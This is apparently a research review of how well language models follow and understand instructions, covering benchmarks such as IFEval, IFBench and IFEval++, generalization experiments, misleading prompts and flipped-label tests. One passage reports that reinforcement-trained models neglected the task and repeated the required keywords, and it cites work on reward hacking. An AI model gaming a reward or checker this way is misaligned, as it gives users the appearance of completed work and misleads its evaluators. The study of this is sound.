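$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

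In other words, a person who gets every keystone example right must have the correct interpretation. The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h.

Suppose that people hold one of three views of haiku: the correct view that the lines have five, seven and five syllables, the view that they have five, eight and five, or the view that any three-line poem counts. A single five-eight-five poem about a train is then a keystone, a test that shows whether a person understands the concept, because only people with the correct view will reject it. A model that accepts any three-line poem mentioning a season would also reject the train poem, but it would wrongly accept a five-eight-five poem about autumn. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing the test without understanding the concept "potemkin understanding". A test designed for people is therefore evidence that a model understands something only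 if the model's possible misunderstandings resemble human ones.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looks for potemkins, which are cases where a model can define a concept but can't use it. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, they doubled the error rate so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

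| Task after a correct definition | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme, then correctly identified that word as not rhyming. Few people would give that combination of answers.

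Many of these errors were real, but there are reasons to doubt that they measure how often models have a non-human kind of understanding. The most important is that the study didn't measure how often people make the same errors. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to this concern with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. This is persuasive for the rhyme, but less so for judging whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding.

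The researchers tried to address this by adding correctly classified examples to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass that standard only 35% of the time. The example-writing task has a different problem, because a model may understand strict dominance in game theory but give an example without the three players the prompt asked for.

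Two automated tests measured how often models disagreed with themselves. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was then asked, in a separate query, which it had produced. The average incoherence score was 0.22, or disagreement in about 11% of cases. In the second, models that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers, some of which were deliberately wrong to catch models that approve everything. The average rate was 0.62, or a grading mismatch in about 31% of cases. The researchers consider this rate a lower bound because a model can also wrongly approve its own mistakes.

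The two tests do not agree well. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had the highest incoherence scores of the nine models, but the lowest and third-lowest rates on the grading test. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the results is about −0.3. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the tests used different material. But if both tests measured the same underlying incoherence well, we would expect them to rank the models similarly, so the study lacks convergent evidence that they do.

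The models are also several generations old, so the rates are a poor estimate for current systems. The keystone argument doesn't depend on the rates, and it applies to instruction-following benchmarks. When a person follows 25 unrelated formatting rules, we can safely assume they can follow a twenty-sixth of similar difficulty, because we know of no one who learns to follow exactly 25. A model with a separate routine for each rule might fail on the twenty-sixth, so we need separate evidence before assuming the same of models.

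Mancoridis and colleagues go further and conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but their evidence comes entirely from outputs. GPT-4o might have had two incompatible encodings of rhyme, or one good encoding that it used when judging whether a word rhymed but failed to use when choosing a word. In the second case, later training could remove the failure by getting the model to use that encoding more reliably, without changing how it represents rhyme.

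Keystones for models would have to rule out the mistakes that models make. Bean and colleagues recommend including items that target known weaknesses, such as the same question phrased in several ways. A human exam rarely needs these, because a student who can answer a question usually recognises it when the wording changes. Researchers have to test whether the same is true of language models.

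## Performance on wordings and kinds of instruction absent from training

Researchers have tested language models on instructions that differ from their training data to varying degrees. The most similar are cousin prompts, which ask for nearly the same thing as a familiar prompt. Other tests use types of constraints that the model hasn't trained on, and the least similar use rules that researchers invented for the test.

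If a later model beats an earlier one on familiar prompts, each explanation predicts how far the gain should extend.

| | Cousin prompts | New constraint types | Invented rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | Gain where the prompt still resembles training data | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Better use | Gain | Gain on types the earlier model already encoded | Gain only if the earlier model already encoded such rules |
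| Changed representation | Gain | Gain within the domain of the new encoding | Gain if that domain includes such rules |

These tests can therefore provide evidence that a gain didn't come from wider training coverage, but they often can't show whether the model's representations changed or the model got better at using the ones it had. Unfamiliar instructions also tend to be harder, so a lower score on them may not be due to unfamiliarity.

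### Cousin prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built a benchmark called IFEval++ by writing nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants rephrase the prompt, and three add a demand that doesn't count towards the score. The last three change a detail of the constraint, such as a word count, or apply the constraint to a different task if it has no detail to change. For example, one original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, and a variant asks for around 450.

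Their measure, reliable@k, gives credit for a group of k cousin prompts only if the model passes every one:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{pass}(y_j) = k\right)$$

Here pass(y_j) is 1 if the reply to prompt j meets its constraints and 0 otherwise, and the outer function is 1 only if all k replies pass. The benchmark averages the result over the 541 groups. With k = 1, this average is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

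Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop from IFEval accuracy to reliable@10, at 18.3%, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, at 61.8%. The last column below shows what reliable@10 would be if a model passed each of the ten prompts independently at its IFEval rate.

| | Original only | Original and one rephrasing | All ten prompts | Ten independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
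| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 78.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 0.4 |

Reliable@10 is a strict metric, so it would fall well below accuracy even if the cousins were no harder than the originals. Both models scored higher than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures were concentrated in certain groups. The middle column better shows the effect of wording. GPT-5 passed one rephrased version of about 97% of the prompts it had originally passed, compared with 82% for Qwen3-0.6B. Rewording therefore affects GPT-5 much less than its drop from accuracy to reliable@10 suggests.

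In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with length limits and varied the requested word count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B could pass with a limit of "at most 600" words and fail with "at most 610". Any reply within 600 words is also within 610, so the model must have written a longer reply to the second prompt. Its success on the first is therefore poor evidence that it was keeping track of the limit.

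Newer models do better on both the original prompts and their cousins. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.6% on IFEval and 27.9% on reliable@10, about 34 and 50 points below GPT-5. GPT-5 cannot have gained its lead on reliable@10 by learning answers to the 541 original prompts, but it could have done so by learning a flexible routine for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types, because the cousins use the same types.

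Some of the remaining unreliability may come from how a model is used. The most effective remedy Dong and colleagues tried was to have the model write several replies and select among them. With this method, Qwen3-4B became more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they describe as the strongest open model. The method didn't change Qwen3-4B's weights, so the model could already produce many of the right answers, although extra attempts also gave it more chances to be right by luck.

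### New constraint types

In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that do not appear in IFEval. Its 300 prompts combine these constraints with unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires every nth word to be in French, and another requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. IFBench checks responses the same way IFEval does, with strict and loose scores.

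GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The Tülu 3 results are more useful for comparing explanations because they come from one eight-billion-parameter model at different points in its training.

| Stage of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
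| Preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Final release | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Preference-trained checkpoint after reinforcement learning on checkable constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap between the two columns as evidence of overfitting to IFEval. Some of the gap must come from overfitting, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Most people would find it easier to write in capitals than to switch to French at every fifth word, even if they had practised neither. The gap therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

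Reinforcement learning raised the IFBench score by 19 points and the IFEval score by 11, but IFEval had less room for improvement. The training removed about 59% of the failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench. By this measure, the gain was smaller on the benchmark less like the training, which is consistent with wider coverage. The training also used 29 further constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues had designed to teach skills such as copying and counting. IFBench tests these skills too, so its constraint types are new but related to the training.

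One of their experiments controls for difficulty by keeping the test fixed and changing only the training. Some models trained on the same range of numbers that the test used, and others on a range that didn't overlap with it. For a limit on the number of sentences, for instance, the test used values from 1 to 20 and the separate training range was 20 to 40. The models trained on the separate range consistently scored lower, so what they learned evidently depended partly on the particular numbers. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

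In another experiment, removing letter-case or format constraints from the training barely lowered the IFEval score. The starting checkpoint already passed 83% of the case constraints and 94% of the format constraints, so the small drop is weak evidence of transfer from other constraints. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the score the most, and those types had the most room for improvement.

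A higher IFEval score can be weak evidence that a model follows new kinds of constraints better. In one comparison that used the same starting checkpoint and prompts, a model scored 89.7 on IFEval's familiar constraint types after reinforcement learning and 79.7 after preference training. On IFBench, which tests new constraint types, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3, a difference well within chance for 300 prompts.

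IFEval can even rank models in the wrong order. Pyatkin and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning to Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, and also directly to the pretrained Llama model, using a prompt format that encouraged it to reason before answering. The model trained directly from Llama scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The one trained from Tülu scored four points higher on IFEval but nearly ten points lower on IFBench.

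Better use of abilities the model already had could explain much of the improvement on IFBench. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own replies, so at first the model can learn only from behavior it already shows occasionally. The trained model also prioritized constraints over the task. When asked to solve a pricing problem for a flower shop and include certain keywords, one model just repeated the keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward for replies that a model of human preferences rated highly. With this reward, the IFBench score was only 30, although the run also differed in length and other settings. If most of the gain depends on neglecting the task, it may reflect a change of priorities more than a better grasp of unfamiliar constraints.

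*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares a newer training method, CALIF, with Pyatkin and colleagues' method. With a small Qwen3 model, CALIF won 229 of 300 head-to-head comparisons on IFBench, tied 34 and lost 37. *LIFT* describes two other benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, that use lists of criteria written by experts. Training on such criteria also improved results on held-out instruction-following benchmarks. This is evidence that gains can extend to benchmarks not used in training, but it doesn't show that they extend to every kind of instruction.

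### String-rewriting rules

Researchers can know exactly which instructions a model has seen if they train it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, did this with rules for replacing one string of letters with another. For example, the rule iss → art turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", since it replaces only the first match. The model receives a rule and an input string and has to write the result. These instructions are very simple, but ordered lists of such rules can carry out any computation.

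The networks were small six-layer transformers of the GPT-2 design. Each trained on a million examples, and only the number of distinct rules varied. There were 5,000 examples per rule with 200 rules, and ten per rule with 100,000. Zhang and colleagues then tested every network on 100,000 examples that used rules absent from training.

The ability to handle unseen rules appeared abruptly at around 400 training rules. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never handled unseen ones, however many examples of each rule they had seen, while networks trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule.

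This change is a clear move from coverage to a general procedure. Extra practice can't explain why networks above the change succeeded, because the amount of data was the same on both sides and these networks had seen fewer examples of each rule. Resemblance to the training examples can't explain it either, at least by Chang and colleagues' definition. A chain of swaps between fragments that produce the same output can't reach a rule with a new replacement string, because the new string changes the output. With 200 rules, a network can get its training examples right by learning a separate response to each rule. To apply an unseen rule, it has to find the first string in the input and replace it with the second, whatever the two strings are.

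However, the change occurred between networks with different training data, not during the training of one network. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine the activations. The successful networks probably encoded rules in a new way, but a network trained on 200 rules might have encoded an unseen rule and failed to act on it. Zhang and colleagues had no theory of why the change occurred where it did.

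A benchmark that mixed seen and unseen rules could have hidden the change almost completely. Suppose every network passes all the items with seen rules, but some networks fail all the items with unseen rules while others pass them. If 20% of the items use unseen rules, the first group scores 80 and the second scores 100. If only 2% do, the scores are 98 and 100, and most readers would take the difference for a minor improvement.

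Easy items can also conceal failure. In a second version of the task, some rules didn't apply to the input, and the correct response was to copy it unchanged. Networks trained on few rules copied the input every time. If copying were correct for half the test items, such a network would score 50% without being able to apply a single unseen rule.

The sharp change can also look gradual on a harder test. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of times the string to be replaced appeared in the input, from 1 to 20, and measured accuracy on unseen rules.

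| Occurrences in the training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

The networks in the first row had learned a procedure that worked for new rules but often failed on inputs with repeated matches. Someone with only these scores might conclude that the networks were improving steadily, when some of them had crossed the threshold for new rules and were failing for another reason.

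The kinds of rules used in training mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks only on strings with a regular pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc) or a repeated block (abcabc). These networks could follow unseen rules with an equally strict pattern, but their accuracy was always zero when the pattern was looser or absent. Training on a mixture of repeated letters and repeated blocks didn't help. After the researchers added mirrored strings such as abccba, networks trained on enough rules could also handle strings without any pattern. A network can therefore generalize within one family of instructions and still fail completely outside it.

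### Tests on pretrained language models

Zhang and colleagues also tested pretrained models, using harder tasks because these models can already replace one string with another. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. The model succeeded only when the rule didn't apply if it had trained on few distinct instructions, but began to perform the full operation on new words when it had trained on more.

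A fuller paper, *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), adds an algebra task. The model receives a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and must apply it inside a longer expression, where a might stand for 2x + 5. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model handled unseen rules better when it had trained on more distinct ones. Variety helped here too, but the researchers do not report a sharp change like the one in the small networks.

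The results on ordinary instructions are easier to explain by what the training data covered. In one experiment, a Mistral model trained on 20,000 examples, mostly mathematics and code, averaged 25.3 on IFEval. Training on 80,000 similar examples gave an average of 24.7, but replacing half of the original 20,000 with general instructions raised the average from 25.3 to 43.9. The general instructions are also much more like IFEval's prompts, so the model may simply have trained on more of the kinds of instruction in the test.

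Coding gives slightly better evidence because the added instructions were unlike the test. A DeepSeek model trained on 20,000 coding examples averaged 64.2 on four coding benchmarks. Replacing 2,000 of the examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5. The best mixture also beat training on 75,000 coding examples, which gave 66.4. The differences are modest and could come from better reading of the problem descriptions as well as from a more general way of following instructions.

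The experiments on real models therefore support the practical advice to train on varied instructions, but they don't establish that a large model switches from separate responses to a general procedure once it has been trained on a certain number of instructions. Pretraining already exposes a model to an enormous variety of requests, so its starting point isn't comparable to that of a network trained on 200 rules.

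### Invented languages

The rules of an invented language can be much more complex than string replacement. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such rules to models in ordinary English, without example outputs. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction tuning, and Qwen with its thinking mode on and off. Each produced 50 outputs per rule.

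The simplest task had a good control. Two prompts listed the same letter pairs, which are rare in English. The first asked for an ordinary English story, while the second presented the pairs as building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A model that merely echoes its prompt should use similar numbers of rare pairs in both stories. In GPT-4o's outputs, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. The Llama model's outputs didn't differ reliably between the two prompts.

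In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with "-qw". When the prompt also specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. The models therefore responded to the instruction's meaning, even though related words are much more common near one another in ordinary text.

Translation was harder. In the easier of two tasks, models had to satisfy about 15 constraints on word forms, tense, word order and meaning, and every model did better than random strings. The harder task had about 17 constraints and required answers mostly in numbers and punctuation, with no characters from the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the correct answer. Qwen in thinking mode had a median of 0.65 and sometimes matched the correct answer exactly. GPT-4o was next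 at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama were at 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues are right that word associations and other surface patterns can't explain these results. But that doesn't rule out wider coverage, since a model could have learned flexible routines from the many grammar exercises and ciphers in its training data. Performance fell sharply on the least familiar rule, as wider coverage would predict, though that rule also had more constraints and stranger symbols. The study compares unrelated models, most of them now old, so it can't show how any one of them changed as it improved.

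The comparison within Qwen is more informative because thinking mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. On the harder translation, Qwen often came close to succeeding with thinking mode on but failed almost completely with it off. It had therefore learned enough to follow much of the rule, but could use what it had learned only when it wrote out intermediate steps. If the two results had come from successive releases, a reader could easily have concluded that the later release represented instructions differently.

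### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar instructions

An instruction can be unfamiliar even if all its words are common. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) calls an instruction unsupported for a task if the pretraining data never paired the two. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model that has mostly seen "revert" in programming may take it to mean "undo".

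Their theory explains how worked examples can overcome a misleading instruction. Let t* be the intended task, t a rival, i the instruction and N the number of examples. Apart from a constant factor for the final question, the odds in favour of the intended task are

$$\frac{P(t^*\mid z)}{P(t\mid z)} = \frac{\pi(t^*)}{\pi(t)}\cdot\frac{p(i\mid t^*)}{p(i\mid t)}\cdot\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid t^*)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid t)}$$

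where z is the whole prompt, π is how common each task was in pretraining, and x_n and y_n are the input and output of an example. Suppose the tasks are equally common, the instruction favours the rival by 1,000 to 1, and each example favours the intended task by 10 to 1. Three examples restore even odds, and six make the intended task 1,000 times as likely. If every example instead carries its own misleading instruction, favouring the rival by 8 to 1, the net gain per example is only 1.25. It then takes 31 examples to reach the same odds.

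For a truly unsupported instruction, p(i | t*) is zero, and no number of examples could raise the probability of the intended task above zero. Tong and colleagues replace the zero with a positive value by extending the model's scores smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. Their result holds only if a real model behaves roughly like this extension.

In one test of this idea, a large Qwen3 model received up to 50 examples of three-digit addition written with the wrong operator. When the operator was always ×, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilized as examples were added. When it varied among ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating, as the theory predicts. The experiment is about stability more than accuracy, but it illustrates how a model can succeed with an unfamiliar instruction by using the examples to identify a task it has already learned. Tests of unfamiliar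 instructions are therefore easier to interpret when they include no examples.

A model can also carry out an unfamiliar task by breaking it into familiar steps. Tong and colleagues trained a small Llama model on six-digit addition, then gave it two plans for adding seven-digit numbers. One plan was made up of familiar operations and gave steadier results than the other, which required seven-digit additions along the way and did worse than answering directly. Similarly, Qwen may have succeeded in thinking mode because many of the steps needed to write the invented language were familiar.

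### Can researchers certify that an instruction is new?

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so an outsider can't be sure that a model has never seen a supposedly new instruction. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own experiment and don't claim that their mismatched operators were absent from pretraining.

To check whether models could have recalled the answers from training, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large public training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in a few unrelated contexts. They also tested whether word-sequence statistics from these corpora would predict the right continuation of their translation prompts, and this worked for one prompt in twelve. Such checks make simple recall unlikely, but they can't rule it out for models such as GPT-4o, whose training data are private. A search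 for exact strings would also miss a similar puzzle in different words.

IFBench's constraints were new to models that finished training before July 2025, but the constraints and the programs that check them have been public since then. A later model could score high because it was trained on the same constraint types, as happened with IFEval.

Researchers can also generate rules at random. There are about 1.4 × 10^14 rules that replace one five-letter string with another, so a randomly chosen one is almost certainly absent from any training set. But the kind of instruction is still familiar, because any large language model has seen people replace one piece of text with another.

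Tests of novelty are more convincing when researchers deliberately withhold something from training. Pyatkin and colleagues could say exactly which constraint types and number ranges they had left out of reinforcement learning, though not what earlier training had included. Zhang and colleagues could account for everything their small networks had seen, but those networks are the least like the models people use, so the strongest evidence about novelty comes from the least representative systems.

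A model may have seen supposedly new constraints in training without evaluators knowing. This hidden exposure is a serious problem for claims of success, because it can make a model look more general than it is. It matters much less for failures. If a model improves on familiar constraints but not on supposedly new ones, having seen the new ones in training would make the failure worse. Comparisons that use the same weights are also fairly safe from this problem. Qwen had the same training data with thinking mode on and off, so hidden exposure alone can't explain why it nearly succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

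## Whether output follows the meaning and purpose of the instruction

A model can give the right answer without using the instruction. If a prompt contains a film review and the options "positive" and "negative", most people could guess the task without reading the instruction, and so could a model that has seen many labelled reviews. To find out how much a model relies on the instruction, researchers change only the instruction and check whether the answer changes.

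### Measuring the effect of an altered instruction

Let S_correct be a model's score with the correct instruction. Let S_altered be the percentage of items on which it still gives the original task's right answer after the researchers change the instruction. The measure is the difference:

$$D = S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{altered}}$$

If a model uses the instruction's meaning, it should stop giving the original answers when a changed instruction requires different ones. If it relies on familiar cues in the input, it should keep giving the original answers about as often as before. For example, a model that always writes 50 words will satisfy an instruction to write 50, but will still write 50 when the instruction changes to 40.

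D is most useful when researchers track it across models. Suppose an early model scores 60 and two versions of a later model both score 76.

| | Correct instruction | Altered instruction | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Later model X | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| Later model Y | 76 | 30 | 46 |

X gains the same 16 points when given the wrong instruction, so the gain probably comes from reading the input better or guessing better. It is not evidence that X handles instructions differently. Y's answers depend on the instruction much more than the earlier model's did, but this is compatible with all three explanations. A model that has only trained on more wordings will also change its answer when the wording changes.

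The largest possible D depends on the alteration. With two possible answers, a model that scores 90 and perfectly obeys an instruction to give the opposite answer will match 10% of the original answers, so D can reach 80. Results from an irrelevant instruction are harder to interpret, because a sensible reader might ignore the instruction and guess the task from the layout. If a model barely beats chance on the original instruction, D will be small under any alteration.

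### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

An early test of this kind used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates in five categories, which differ in the words that accompany the two sentences.

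| Category | Example of the added words |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | None |

Webson and Pavlick tested models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained most of them on 4 to 256 labelled examples, but gave GPT-3, the largest, 16 examples in its prompt. Under these conditions, every model did about as well with irrelevant prompt templates as with instructive ones. They write that every model did better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template, but their summary of the significance tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5 model.

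Labelled examples weaken the test because they teach the task, so the instruction adds little. A person who had seen 32 solved problems might also ignore an odd question. The results without examples are therefore more informative, though most of the models scored only slightly above chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, which had been instruction-tuned on many other tasks but not on natural language inference. The table shows whether each T0 model did significantly better with instructive templates than with the other kinds.

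| Model | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters | No | No | No | Yes |
| T0, 11 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T0++, 11 billion, more training datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sensitivity to the instruction increased with model size and, at the same size, with the variety of the instruction tuning. The trend is based on only three models, but an aggregate score under correct instructions would not show this kind of trend.

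Even T0++ did suspiciously well with some of the wrong prompts. It scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a question about whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. After training on 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, the smallest model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant the sentence followed than when "no" did. A three-billion-parameter T0 model learned faster from a misleading question with yes-or-no answers than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

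Webson and Pavlick conclude that the models don't understand prompts in the way people do, and they reject two other explanations. The first is that a model understands the instruction but lacks the skill to carry it out. Such a model would do equally badly with good and bad instructions, so this can't explain equal scores that are well above chance. The second is that a model understands the instruction but ignores it. A model that ignored its prompts altogether would do equally well with all of them, and most of these models did worse with at least some of the templates. The conclusion seems right for these models, although Webson and Pavlick relied on their own expectations of what a person would do.

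### Training on instructions without their meaning

Instruction tuning trains models to follow instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that a model could gain almost as much from instructions with most of the meaning removed. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on a collection of more than 800 English tasks, keeping 119 for testing. They reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of permitted answers and deleted the definitions of other tasks entirely. The model trained and tested this way scored almost the same as one trained and tested with full definitions.

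With up to 50 training items per task, models trained on worked examples that had the right format but wrong answers scored almost the same as models trained on correct ones. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower the scores, so the models relied on examples when answering even though they hadn't needed correct ones in training.

Much of the benefit on classification tasks came from learning which answers the prompt allowed. Before instruction tuning, the model gave a permitted answer 27% of the time and the right answer about 13% of the time. After training on one item per task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted answer at random scores 42.6%, so a developer who saw only the rise in right answers could easily overestimate how well the model had learned to follow instructions. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, so it did learn something beyond the format.

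Answer format can also change which model ranks higher. T0 scored 34.0% on these classification tasks and Kung and Peng's model scored 44.3% after ten training items per task, but only 65% of T0's answers were permitted. When the researchers restricted both models to permitted answers, T0 scored 51.3% and their own model 47.1%. T0's weights were the same in both tests, so it grasped the tasks better than its first score suggested.

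A model trained and tested with simplified definitions never sees the full ones, so these experiments don't measure D. They did measure D in one of their additional experiments, by giving Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model, the same test with full and with simplified definitions.

| | Full definition | Simplified definition | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (exact match) | 45.1 | 41.7 | 3.4 |
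| Other tasks (word overlap with a reference answer) | 44.4 | 34.8 | 9.6 |

The difference on classification tasks had little room to be larger, because Alpaca started only about two points above random guessing. On the other tasks, Alpaca made real use of the definition, but it kept 78% of its score when given only one worked example.

These models are now several generations old, and some later ones respond much more strongly to what an instruction means. The letter-pair experiment by Zimmerman and colleagues in effect tested altered instructions by giving GPT-4o the same list with two different requests. Changing the request had a far larger effect than any alteration in the 2021 and 2023 studies, but the task is different, and D on one task is weak evidence of D on another.

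### Negated questions

Larger models sometimes do worse when an instruction goes against a familiar pattern. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which performance falls as models grow. One of its eleven winning tasks, Negation QA, consists of questions that contain a negation. In another, Redefine, a model might be told to treat numbers as text and not compute anything, then asked for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1,107 and answers 1.

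*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the competition. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, including Redefine. It fell and then rose on six, including Negation QA, and rose throughout on one.

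They suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that the model should resist. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the one in the prompt. They didn't test this explanation, but a simple calculation shows how it could work. Suppose each question has two options. Let r be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer without the "not", and n the share of those on which it takes the "not" into account. When it doesn't know the answer, it guesses. Its accuracy on negated questions is

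$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) + rn = \tfrac{1}{2} + r\left(n-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

More knowledge therefore lowers the score as long as the model overlooks more than half of the negations. The invented figures below show what happens if n rises steadily.

| Model | Knows the plain answer (r) | Applies the "not" (n) | Score on plain questions | Score on negated questions | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
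| Small | 10% | 10% | 55 | 46 | 1 |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 85 | 36 | 21 |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Very large | 95% | 70% | 97.5 | 69 | 66.5 |

The score on negated questions falls by 10 points and then rises by 33, while the share of negations the model applies rises by 20 points at each step. D rises throughout because, under these assumptions, it equals r × n, the share of questions on which the model has learned the answer and applies the "not". By this measure, the medium model responds more to the negation than the small one, even though it scores lower.

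PaLM's results also give some support to better use. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, scores on the four tasks that had kept getting worse with model size became U-shaped or flat, and the 540-billion-parameter model improved on all four. An example doesn't change the weights, so the model must already have been able to follow the instructions better than it did without one. When the worked examples also spelled out the reasoning, scores on Negation QA improved steadily with model size. On Redefine, only the largest model gained, by about six points.

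The upturns were often small. Without examples, even the best model was close to chance on Negation QA. Variation between random seeds can also produce a U-shaped average, as it did in the counting experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. One PaLM model per size isn't enough to rule that out.

### Flipped labels

Researchers can also convey an altered task through worked examples. Suppose a prompt labels enthusiastic film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", then presents a new review. A model that follows the examples will reverse the usual label, while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words won't.

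Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test with 16 examples per label in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy well below 50% means the model followed the flipped labels. Small models mostly kept to the usual labels. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, even at its largest size. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. That gives a D of 67.8 out of a possible 80.6, so the model mostly followed the flipped labels.

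PaLM provides the cleanest comparison by size because its versions shared the same training data. Its accuracy with flipped labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, stayed at or above chance at every size. Yet instruction tuning helped when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". With those labels, the eight-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at learning new labels and more likely to keep to the usual meaning of familiar ones.

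Further training partly undid this. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM on classification examples that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols in place of the natural labels, so the model could work out what each symbol meant only from the examples. They then tested it on flipped labels, which had not appeared in this training. Here they also flipped the answer key, so higher accuracy means the model followed the flipped labels more often. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 points in the 62-billion model and 34.0 points in the 540-billion model.

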